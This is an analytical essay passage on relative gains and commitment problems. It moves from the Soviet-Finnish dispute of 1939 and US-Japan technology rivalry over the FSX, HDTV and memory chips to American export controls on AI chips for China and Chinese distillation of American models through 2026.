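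The two sides can also try to preserve the military balance, as the 1920 treaty did by barring Finland from fortifying several islands and from placing long-range guns on part of its coast. Or a state that gains strength can give its rival something of equal military value. Fearon notes that European powers used to allow each other such compensation to make preventive war less likely. In 1939 Moscow offered Finland twice as much land as it demanded in return, but the forests of Soviet Karelia could not replace a defensible frontier. Moscow's consent to Finnish fortifications on the Åland Islands was more useful, though the islands lay far from the isthmus.

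Compensation is harder when the source of strength is difficult to divide or return. This problem is also relevant to the commitment problem that *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts between states competing to develop superintelligent AI.

### Doubts about the Finnish case

Finland was so much weaker than the Soviet Union that Fearon's theory does not easily explain why it fought. A very weak state should normally give way, since war is already worth little to it. In a note to the 1996 paper, Fearon lists Finland among small states that fought major powers despite near-certain defeat. He suggests that such states may want a reputation for being hard to conquer, hope for outside help, or have leaders whose interests differ from those of their citizens.

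Historians disagree about whether Stalin wanted a security zone around Leningrad or the whole of Finland. On 2 December 1939, Moscow signed a treaty with a puppet Finnish government under the communist Otto Kuusinen. According to the Press Association's *Soviet and Puppet Group*, the treaty included a lease of Hanko. If Stalin had intended from the start to take over the country, his hostility would explain Finland's refusal of the Soviet demands without any commitment problem. But the puppet government appeared only after the invasion, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in October.

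Hidden information probably also mattered, as Fearon acknowledges. Each side had reason to exaggerate its determination, and the Soviet losses suggest that Moscow badly underestimated Finnish resistance. Finland might also have refused because it cared about its neutrality and the people who would lose their homes, regardless of how conceding would affect later negotiations.

Later events partly support the Finnish fears. The Baltic states had accepted Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in August 1940. Finland kept its independence after losing Hanko and the isthmus, but Moscow continued to press it. In a dispatch from Moscow in August 1940, Paasikivi (1941), who had led the Finnish delegation in 1939, reported Molotov's complaint that a former minister still had influence behind the scenes. Papers from the Foreign Ministry of Finland (1941) show that by December Finland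 was reassuring Moscow about its plans for closer cooperation with Sweden. Finland's survival does not show that it could safely have accepted the Soviet terms in 1939, because by 1940 Stalin had learned how hard Finland would be to conquer.

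## American fears of Japanese technology, 1985 to 1995

In 1989 a majority of Americans believed that Japan's economic power threatened their security more than the Soviet Union's military power did. Japan was an ally with modest armed forces and no nuclear weapons. Americans feared that Japanese firms would take over one advanced industry after another, with each success making the next one easier.

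Mastanduno (1998), in *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, reports the 1989 belief and notes that Americans were slow to recognise their relative decline. The American share of world output fell from 45 per cent in the late 1940s, when other economies were in ruins, to 25 per cent by the late 1960s. It then stayed roughly the same for twenty years, so the worry peaked long after most of the decline. But a steady share of world output could hide losses in the few industries that mattered most. Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, warned that failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power.

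### Why high technology seemed different

Making a complicated product gets cheaper with practice. In a chip factory, engineers gradually find the causes of defects, and more of the chips on each silicon wafer work. If each doubling of a firm's past output cuts its unit cost by 20 per cent, then

unit cost = c × (past output)^(−b)

with b equal to 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

Suppose that firm A has made 120 million memory chips and firm B 100 million, and that customers buy 200 million a year. Each firm charges 10 per cent more than its cost. The ratio of A's sales to B's is the ratio of B's price to A's, raised to a power k that measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper supplier. Memory chips from different firms are almost interchangeable, so let k be 10. These numbers are illustrative, with B's initial cost set at 100:

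| Year | A's past output (millions) | B's past output (millions) | A's unit cost | B's unit cost | A's share of the year's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 64% |
| 2 | 249 | 171 | 75 | 84 | 77% |
| 3 | 402 | 218 | 64 | 78 | 88% |
| 4 | 578 | 242 | 57 | 75 | 94% |

A starts with 20 per cent more experience than B, which lets it undercut B by about 6 per cent. By the fourth year, A has made 2.4 times as many chips as B, and its costs are 24 per cent lower than B's.

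Learning alone does not produce this result. A's lead in experience grows only if b × k is greater than 1, so k has to exceed 3.1. If customers were attached to their suppliers and k were therefore 2, A would make 53 per cent of the first year's sales, less than its 55 per cent share of past output, so its lead would shrink.

The leader, A, also earns 3.3 times B's profits over the four years and can spend the money on a factory for the next generation of chips. A government can help a firm get this initial lead by reserving the home market for it. *Mercantile Realism and Japanese Foreign Policy* (Heginbotham and Samuels, 1996) reports that Japan effectively shut out American products and capital under a 1950 law and other controls, while Japanese firms could sell freely in the United States. When the American chipmaker Texas Instruments tried to enter Japan in the 1960s, Japanese officials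 warned that American pressure on the company's behalf could damage US-Japan relations.

An advantage in one industry may also spread to others. A country that makes many televisions buys many chips and screens, and its suppliers can use that experience to make better parts for computers and weapons. Rhonda Crane, writing about the choice of an American standard for advanced television, compared these links between industries to a food chain.

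In the 1980s economists developed these ideas into strategic trade theory, which shows how a subsidy can win an industry for a country. Suppose an American and a Japanese firm are each considering a new product. A firm that enters alone earns 100, but each loses 10 if both enter. If Japan promises its firm a subsidy of 20, that firm makes money whatever the American firm does. The American firm then stays out, and Japan gains 100 after subtracting the subsidy. If the United States pays the same subsidy, both firms enter and each country loses 10.

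A government that cares only about its own gain would let Japan have the industry. Under Grieco's formula, however, a government would match the subsidy if s, its sensitivity to gaps, were above 0.1, because it would then accept a loss of 10 to avoid falling 100 behind. Even a mild concern about relative gains can therefore start a subsidy race that leaves both countries worse off.

John Matthews's 1996 article *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* argues that relative gains matter when they are cumulative. A's lead in the table is cumulative while the same chip stays on the market. By the end of the fourth year, A has made 766 million chips and B 254 million, and A's costs are 30 per cent lower than B's. Whether A can carry that advantage into the next generation depends on how much of the old experience is still useful. If only 5 per cent of it is, and each firm also has general know-how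 equivalent to the experience of making 100 million chips, A starts the next generation with costs only 6 per cent below B's, about the same advantage it had at the start.

### The FSX fighter

In a 1991 article, *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, Mastanduno compared three disputes with Japan, over a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. He found that concern about relative gains influenced the policy debate in all three, but that the resulting policy did not always reflect it.

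The FSX was to be Japan's first world-class fighter since the Second World War. According to *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a history written for the US Air Force, senior American officials began trying in the summer of 1985 to stop Japan from developing it alone. They wanted the two countries' forces to use compatible equipment, and they thought Japan could spend its defence money more efficiently. They also feared that an independent arms industry would make it easier for Japan to follow an independent security policy. After several years of difficult negotiations, Japan agreed to develop a modified American F-16 with the United States.

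When the agreement reached Congress in early 1989, critics called it a giveaway of aerospace technology to the country's toughest economic rival. They feared that Japanese firms would use what they learned from the F-16 to build airliners. The State and Defense Departments had negotiated the deal without the government's economic agencies. According to Mastanduno, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative forced them to reopen it and won a place in future negotiations of this kind, but reopening the deal did considerable diplomatic damage. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a congressional resolution that would have set further conditions. Development began in April 1990, almost five years after the first American approach.

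The Pentagon was willing to give Japan all the necessary F-16 data because it wanted to keep Japan from designing its own aircraft. Congress and the Commerce Department undermined this aim by trying to restrict the data, which gave Japanese engineers more reason to design their own. After the dispute, Japan decided to write the flight-control software itself. Japanese engineers also kept changing the design, and Lorell concludes that the FSX became a virtually new Japanese fighter broadly based on the F-16. American officials argued about what technology Japan might take from the aircraft and paid too little attention to what Japan was learning by redesigning it.

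Lorell also finds that critics greatly overestimated the commercial value of American defence technology to Japanese industry. He expected the FSX to greatly improve Japan's ability to develop weapons but do little for its ability to build airliners. Later events support the second prediction. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the FSX's main contractor, spent years trying to develop a regional passenger jet and gave up in 2023.

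### Satellites and high-definition television

American firms led the world in communications satellites, and American officials wanted to keep Japan from using a protected market to catch up. The Japanese government was buying satellites from domestic firms to help them gain experience. In 1989 the United States targeted this practice under Super 301, a provision of its 1988 trade law that allowed sanctions for unfair trade. In June 1990 Japan agreed to buy satellites through open competition, except those for research and development. The agreement was not legally binding, but Japan largely kept to it, and American firms won most of the commercial orders that followed.

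The agreement deprived Japanese firms of the early sales they needed to move down the learning curve and reduce their costs. American policy fit the fear of a rival's gains more closely in this dispute than in the other two. But a government that only wanted to help its satellite makers sell more abroad would have chosen the same policy.

High-definition television (HDTV) raised the broadest fears. Japan's public broadcaster had worked on it since the 1960s, and hardly any American firms still made televisions. Supporters of a government programme argued that without one the United States would lose the market for chips and screens as well as television sets. The Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, tried to stop the erosion of commercial manufacturing in semiconductors and HDTV, efforts that the Economic Policy Institute (1989) called unprecedented in American history. An electronics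 trade association asked for more than $1 billion in federal support. The Bush administration refused, largely because its economic advisers opposed choosing industries to subsidise, and in 1990 it removed the DARPA director who had promoted HDTV.

Japan's early start in high-definition television (HDTV) turned out to be of limited use, because its broadcaster had gained experience with an analogue system that would soon be obsolete. In 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed a fully digital one. The United States adopted a digital standard in 1996, and Japan later abandoned its analogue system. Beltz, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, had cited the Japanese and European HDTV programmes as examples in arguing that governments plan badly for such markets because consumer tastes and technical change are so hard to predict.

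The fears about manufacturing had some basis. Zenith, the last large American television maker, came under South Korean control in 1995, and flat-screen production became concentrated in East Asia. But American firms remained strong in processors, software and military electronics without a domestic television industry, so the supposed food chain was weaker than its proponents believed.

### Prosperity or security

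Liberman objected that earlier studies confused the pursuit of prosperity with the pursuit of security. His objection applies to the FSX dispute too, but the division within the American government helps distinguish the two motives. If fear of Japan as a future enemy had driven the opposition to the FSX agreement, the Pentagon should have been the agency most reluctant to share technology. It was the most willing, and the Commerce Department led the resistance. This is good evidence that the 1989 dispute was mainly about industry. The Pentagon's original attempt to stop Japan from developing a fighter independently fits a security motive better, since the Pentagon wanted to keep Japan dependent on the alliance.

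Japan was an American ally, which is a problem for any explanation based on military fear. By Gowa's reasoning, the United States should have welcomed Japanese gains unless it doubted that Japan would stay an ally. Such doubts were more reasonable in 1989 than before, because the Soviet threat that had held the two countries together was disappearing. Even so, few American officials expected to fight Japan.

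Japan's behaviour was similar. Heginbotham and Samuels find that Japan was much more sensitive to relative gains when dealing with the United States and Western Europe than with China, although the United States was its main ally and China its most important potential military challenger. They call this approach mercantile realism, in which governments regard industrial and technological strength as central to national security. The concept describes Japanese policy well, but it makes Liberman's distinction harder to apply, because a government that defines security this way will treat the loss of any advanced industry as a security loss.

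American policy towards Japan changed with economic and security conditions. President Bush's summit in Tokyo in early 1992 was meant to emphasise common security interests, but became a sales mission for American cars and other goods. Two years later, trade talks between President Clinton and Japan collapsed. By April 1996 Clinton was playing down trade disputes and emphasising the alliance. Mastanduno attributes the change partly to North Korea's nuclear programme and China's military threats against Taiwan, and partly to the recovery of the American economy while Japan's stagnated. The greater danger in Asia made Japan more valuable as an ally. If Americans had resisted Japanese gains mainly because they feared war, that danger might have been expected to increase their resistance.

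Americans may also have overestimated how much the Japanese government was helping its firms. In 1989, according to the magazine Regulation, it spent no more than 0.03 per cent of GNP on research intended to promote industrial development, and nearly five times as much on alternative energy. The figure leaves out import barriers, government purchasing and cheap credit, which might have helped firms more than research grants. Still, government research spending this small is unlikely to explain much of Japan's success in electronics.

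### Why the lead in memory chips did not compound

Dynamic random-access memory chips, or DRAMs, hold the data that a computer is using. American firms invented them and dominated the market in the 1970s, but by the late 1980s Japanese firms sold more than 70 per cent of the world's supply. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, left the business in 1985. If the learning curve worked as the table suggests, Japanese firms should have become almost impossible to challenge.

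Samsung of South Korea became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s, and Korean firms overtook the Japanese industry as a whole by the end of the decade. In 1999 NEC and Hitachi began to merge their DRAM businesses into a company called Elpida. Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, and the American firm Micron bought it in 2013.

Chipmakers' costs fell with experience, but the advantage was harder to keep than many people had assumed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that each doubling of output cut costs by about 20 per cent, the rate used in the table. They also found that what a firm learned from one generation of memory chip usually helped it little with the next. New generations arrived about every three years, so a follower with enough money had regular chances to start again on nearly equal terms.

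Firms also learned from one another. Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one it made itself, and that this knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them. If A and B learned from each other at this rate and their sales were unchanged, A's cost advantage at the end of the fourth year would be 15 per cent rather than 30. B's lower costs would also have won it more sales during those years. Samsung sped up its own learning by licensing a chip design from Micron and a production process from Sharp, a Japanese company.

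American policy also helped the Korean firms. A 1986 agreement with Japan set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips to protect American producers, but most of those producers had already left the DRAM market. The higher prices increased Japanese firms' profits and made it easier for Samsung to enter. A policy meant to reduce one rival's gains helped a third country displace that rival, as Snidal's work on relative gains among several competitors would predict.

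Japan's wider economy added to its electronics companies' problems. Share and property prices collapsed from 1990, growth slowed, and the companies became less willing to build new factories during downturns, while Korean firms kept building. Meanwhile, more of the profit in computing went to makers of processors and software, where American firms led. Intel had moved its money and engineers into processors after leaving DRAMs, and it led a more profitable market than the one it had lost.

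Of these explanations, the weak link between chip generations matters most for the question of cumulative gains. Slow growth explains why Japan in particular fell behind, but Japan could not have lost the market so quickly if a large lead in past production had given its firms a lasting cost advantage. With such an advantage, they could have kept winning even with modest investment. The memory industry had increasing returns within each generation but much weaker ones across generations. This distinction also matters for AI training chips, which the United States now restricts to slow China's progress.

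### Lower relative income and higher welfare

In *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, Huang, Kleinman and colleagues (2025) estimate how growth in Japan and China affected the United States, using a trade model with data on 75 countries from 1960 to 2020. They infer each country's productivity and trade costs from the data, then change only Japan's or China's productivity in the model and calculate what would have happened to other countries.

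When a foreign country grows richer, its people buy more American goods, which raises American wages. The country also produces cheaper goods that compete with American ones, though American consumers benefit from the lower prices. The American share of world income falls partly because the world total grows. If the United States produces 40 out of a world total of 100 and Japan's output grows from 5 to 15, the American share drops from 40 to 36 per cent even though the United States produces as much as before.

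The growth of both Japan and China reduced America's share of world income and raised its welfare, measured as real income. The gains in welfare were very small. Those from Chinese growth come to less than 0.2 per cent, and those from Japanese growth to less than 0.1 per cent. The model's formula for real income shows why:

real income = productivity × (1 / share of spending on domestic goods)^(1/θ)

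Here θ measures how strongly trade responds to costs, and Huang and colleagues set it at 4. If Americans spent 90 per cent of their income on domestic goods, foreign trade would make their real income only 2.7 per cent higher than it would be with no trade. A single trading partner's growth can change that figure only slightly, whereas a 1 per cent rise in American productivity raises real income by about 1 per cent.

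Japan's productivity rose rapidly towards the American level, briefly passed it in the early 1990s and then fell back. In the model, the American share of world income recovered as Japan declined relative to the United States, but Americans, including those who had feared Japan's rise, became slightly worse off as consumers. Some of the rise and fall in measured productivity probably reflects the yen's great strength in the early 1990s, because Huang and colleagues value output at market exchange rates.

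The estimates do not settle the debate over high technology, because the model leaves out security and treats each economy as a single industry with productivity taken as given, so no country can gain a lasting advantage by producing more chips. But the estimates do weaken one argument for tolerating Japanese growth, since even minor harm to security could outweigh a gain of less than 0.1 per cent. The main reasons not to fear Japan's rise are therefore the alliance and how quickly Japan's technological lead faded.

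## American limits on AI chips for China

Japan's lead in memory chips faded partly because a rival with enough money could buy new machines and start again with each generation. Since 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from doing the same with the chips that train and run AI models. It restricts both the finished chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, and the machines China would need to make its own. It has kept its policy on the machines fairly steady but has reversed its policy on the chips several times.

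### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

For years American officials let China buy advanced chips and tools once they were a couple of generations old. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" in a speech in September 2022. For technologies as fundamental as advanced chips, he said, the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* calls this the Sullivan doctrine and describes semiconductors, AI and quantum computing as "force-multiplying" technologies, which makes them cumulative resources in Van Evera's sense.

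Suppose each generation of chip is three times as powerful as the last. Under a sliding scale, a rival that always buys two generations behind has chips a ninth as powerful as the best ones, now and in ten years. If the seller freezes the limit instead, the gap triples with every new generation. A sliding scale is enough for a government that feels safe as long as the ratio stays constant. Sullivan's policy makes more sense if even a large constant lead might not be enough, or if the rival would use the chips to catch up.

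On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued export controls on advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, one aim was to strangle China's AI and supercomputing industries.

Under the chip limit, a chip needed a licence if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 chips and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials had put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. They also underestimated Chinese manufacturing.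 The equipment rules were meant to keep China from making circuits smaller than 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in October 2023 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It stopped relying on link speed and adopted total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP was only about 2,400, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models for users. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time was on America's side, even though the rules gave China more reason to develop substitutes.

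The Bureau of Industry and Security issued two more rules at the end of Biden's term. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to more chipmaking tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. In January 2025, the Bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

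### Sales refused, allowed and stopped

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In April it had begun requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in effect stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

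The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of applications to export advanced chips to China in January. The Bureau had presumed that it would refuse these applications, but it now reviews each one case by case if the chip qualifies. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

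Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments to China of a product such as the H200 may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. This cap is an unusually explicit limit on relative gains. American customers can also buy newer chips that China cannot.

Applicants asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Three people told The Information that the head of the Bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports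 to China*).

Far fewer chips arrived. The records that the committee released cover December 2025 to May 2026, and officials had marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. In August Beijing let in a limited number but required ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But Washington normally refused licences for Chinese companies' sites in third countries, so few places can have satisfied both governments.

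In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of the number approved. She added that Nvidia had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

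Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after allegations about his relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. That day House speaker Mike Johnson said Congress increasingly agreed on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### The rules in December 2026

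Until November, Chinese companies could avoid the limits on shipments by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau had confirmed in May that exporters needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's own data centre abroad. A Malaysian company, however, could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and lawyers set out its terms in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 5 December, these were the main rules:

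| Transaction | American rule |
|---|---|
| H200s and weaker controlled chips exported from the United States to China | Case-by-case review, with the January conditions |
| More powerful chips to China, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Presumption of refusal |
| Controlled chips to a Chinese company's site in a third country | Presumption of refusal |
| Controlled chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Licence required |
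| Controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, with an exception for many American companies |
| Weights of advanced AI models | The 2025 control formally withdrawn |

Data centres that already exceed the rental limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or reduce the service. The limit applies to a single site or to several that work together as one.

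Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. The leading companies train their models on far more chips, but a patient developer could still do useful work within the limit. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have nearly the same TPP as H200s, so it would take roughly five months on 760 chips. A Chinese company could also rent from several unconnected sites, although it would struggle to combine them in one training run.

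Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, although the Bureau is part of the Commerce Department. Departments had also fought over the FSX fighter, but in 1989 it was the Commerce Department that wanted tighter limits.

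Congress may soon reduce the administration's discretion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Bureau already refuses these sales by default, but it can change its own policy, as it did with the H200.

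### What each side gains from a sale

The buyer's use of a chip sold to China partly determines how much weight to give the sale's security externality. A company can use the chip to train a model, serve customers or run research experiments, and can switch between these uses quickly.

A chip can't make more chips, and newer ones make it obsolete within several years, so it is more like the oil the United States sold to Japan than like a shipyard. The gain from a chip becomes cumulative if its owner uses it to discover better training methods, which remain useful after the chip is scrapped, or to earn money to invest. The gains from chipmaking machines are more clearly cumulative, because the machines produce chips for many years and give engineers practice in making them. An American government worried about cumulative gains therefore has a stronger reason to withhold the machines than the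 chips.

The effect of a sale on the gap also depends on what each side would have done without it. Suppose a Chinese company buys 100 chips from Nvidia and could have bought the equivalent of 40 from Huawei instead. The sale raises China's computing power by the equivalent of 60 chips. If Nvidia has chips to spare, it earns additional revenue on all 100, and American customers lose nothing. If chips are so scarce that American customers would have bought 90 of them, Nvidia gains revenue on only 10, and American computing power falls by 90 chips.

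This is why the January rule requires exporters to certify that American orders will not suffer. The same issue raises Kim's question about alternative partners. Nvidia has many other customers and China has few other sources of comparable chips, so Kim's theory would predict restrictions.

Revenue from China can pay for research that keeps Nvidia ahead, but so far the amounts have been small. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales in one quarter, about 4 per cent of its total revenue of $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. It spent roughly a tenth of its revenue on research in its 2025 financial year, and at that rate the Chinese sales would add $240 million to its research spending. Filling all the applications for 3.4 million chips would have brought in about $100 billion at $30,000 each, a large sum even for Nvidia. But sales on that scale would also transform China's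 computing power, so the harm would grow along with the revenue.

### Dependence and substitutes

Advocates of selling argue more from the effect on China's own chip industry. Huang, whose company, Nvidia, profits from the sales, said in May 2025 that export controls had failed. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, and he thought the controls had energized Chinese competitors and brought them more government support. Two months later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States should sell China enough chips for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

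Developers write much of their software for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes work. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer users to find faults in its software, less money for the next design and less production experience. The learning curve that Americans feared in Japanese electronics would favour American firms. China would also depend on American chips and have more to lose if Washington stopped sales in a crisis, as Japan did when it relied on American oil.

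Chip companies do not oppose all controls. In comments on the Diffusion Rule, their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), called export controls an important tool for protecting national security.

The argument about substitutes holds only if Nvidia's sales replace Huawei's. At present they mostly would not, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and cannot meet Chinese demand. Beijing can also reserve customers for Huawei by limiting imports, as it did in 2026 while Washington was approving sales. Huang could fairly reply that American controls had convinced Beijing to do this. But if so, the damage is hard to undo, because Chinese officials have seen Washington cut off the H20, restore it and restrict other chips, and they would be reckless to depend on another promise.

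The case for selling would be stronger if Huawei could produce enough chips to meet China's needs. Each Nvidia sale would then add little to China's computing power and take a customer from Huawei. American controls on chipmaking machines delay this. Huawei's manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced machines, so they will find it harder to catch up than Samsung did in memory chips.

### The case for refusing

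Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected the most capable AI systems to need millions of chips. If China could not get that many, he wrote, the United States and its allies might gain at least a temporary lead, which could become durable because AI would help to build better AI. His argument depends on this feedback in AI research, which the next section examines. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips.

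A more modest argument, which requires no such feedback, is that H200 sales help China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* makes this argument. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave it some support in a 2024 interview, saying that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company but money was not.

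Supporters of controls also doubt that officials can separate civilian buyers from military ones. CSIS attributes this difficulty to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to give the armed forces the best commercial AI. If licensed chips help Alibaba to build a better model, the armed forces can benefit without owning any of the chips. Some of the trade theory discussed earlier assigns a fixed share of each export to the military. But many users can use the same model, so the armed forces may gain much more than their share of chip purchases suggests.

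This argument could justify refusing most trade in advanced goods, because almost any civilian technology can help an army eventually. Its advocates tend to overlook this problem. Grinberg's concept of conversion time offers a way to limit the argument. An AI model that finds weaknesses in computer networks can be useful to a military within days, whereas a more efficient factory may take years to affect the balance of forces.

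The effect of the controls also depends on enforcement. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, this would be 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were about a tenth of that. Enforcement may therefore have mattered more to China's computing power than the decisions about the H200.

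The evidence from 2026 favors refusing to sell as long as Nvidia has other customers and Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand. Repeated reversals are harder to defend than either selling or refusing to sell. They gave Beijing a reason to build substitutes, as a ban would, but still let in some of the chips a ban would have stopped.

### Computing power and the model gap

Estimates of each country's computing power are rough because companies do not publish complete figures. In May 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The list covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. It also sorted clusters by location, so China's share excluded chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

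A newer comparison gives a larger gap but covers only one data centre on each side. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The national gap could be much smaller if China has many medium-sized sites, so this figure is a better guide to the largest training run each country could do in one place. Epoch found that energy is not China's main constraint. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for each unit of electricity.

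Huawei's chips are already useful for serving customers. DeepSeek said that the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). American controls can affect the use of Huawei's chips less easily than imports of Nvidia chips, and a company that serves customers with Huawei's chips can reserve its Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek's statement is weaker evidence that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's in training, where thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks.

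The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If computing power in the leading country doubles every seven months, a fivefold lead in computing power is equivalent to about 16 months, and a 14-fold lead to about 27. Chinese developers have therefore done better than their share of the chips would suggest.

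Several things could explain this. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, and they rent others abroad. They can also learn directly from American models. The best American companies divide their computing power among more users and projects. Comparisons of released models leave out unreleased ones, so the true gap may be longer than seven months.

### Learning from the leader's models

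Distillation is a way of training one AI model on the output of another. A developer sends a stronger model, the teacher, a large number of questions and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. If the developer can see the probability p that the teacher gives each possible next word, it adjusts the student's probabilities q to minimise

−Σ p × log q

This is smallest when the student gives every word the same probability as the teacher does. Companies that sell access to their models usually reveal only the words the model chose. The student can learn from those too, but it needs more examples.

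In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how effective distillation can be by training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from its own R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale trial and error instead. Distillation is more useful for catching up with the best existing models than for surpassing them, which the researchers concluded might still require stronger underlying models and more trial-and-error training.

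On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and both companies would gain from action against Chinese competitors.

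*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. The second view seems more likely, because distillation still requires a capable base model, and building one takes chips, data and skilled engineers. But the two views are compatible if distillation cut the gap from twelve months to seven.

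A simple extension of the growth model shows why copying matters to the question of cumulative gains. Suppose the leader's capability quadruples every year, while the follower's own work would double its capability. Copying multiplies the follower's yearly growth by the leader's lead in ratio raised to the power c, because there is more to learn from a teacher that is further ahead. The gap stops changing when both grow at the same rate:

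lead in ratio = (leader's yearly growth / follower's own yearly growth)^(1/c)

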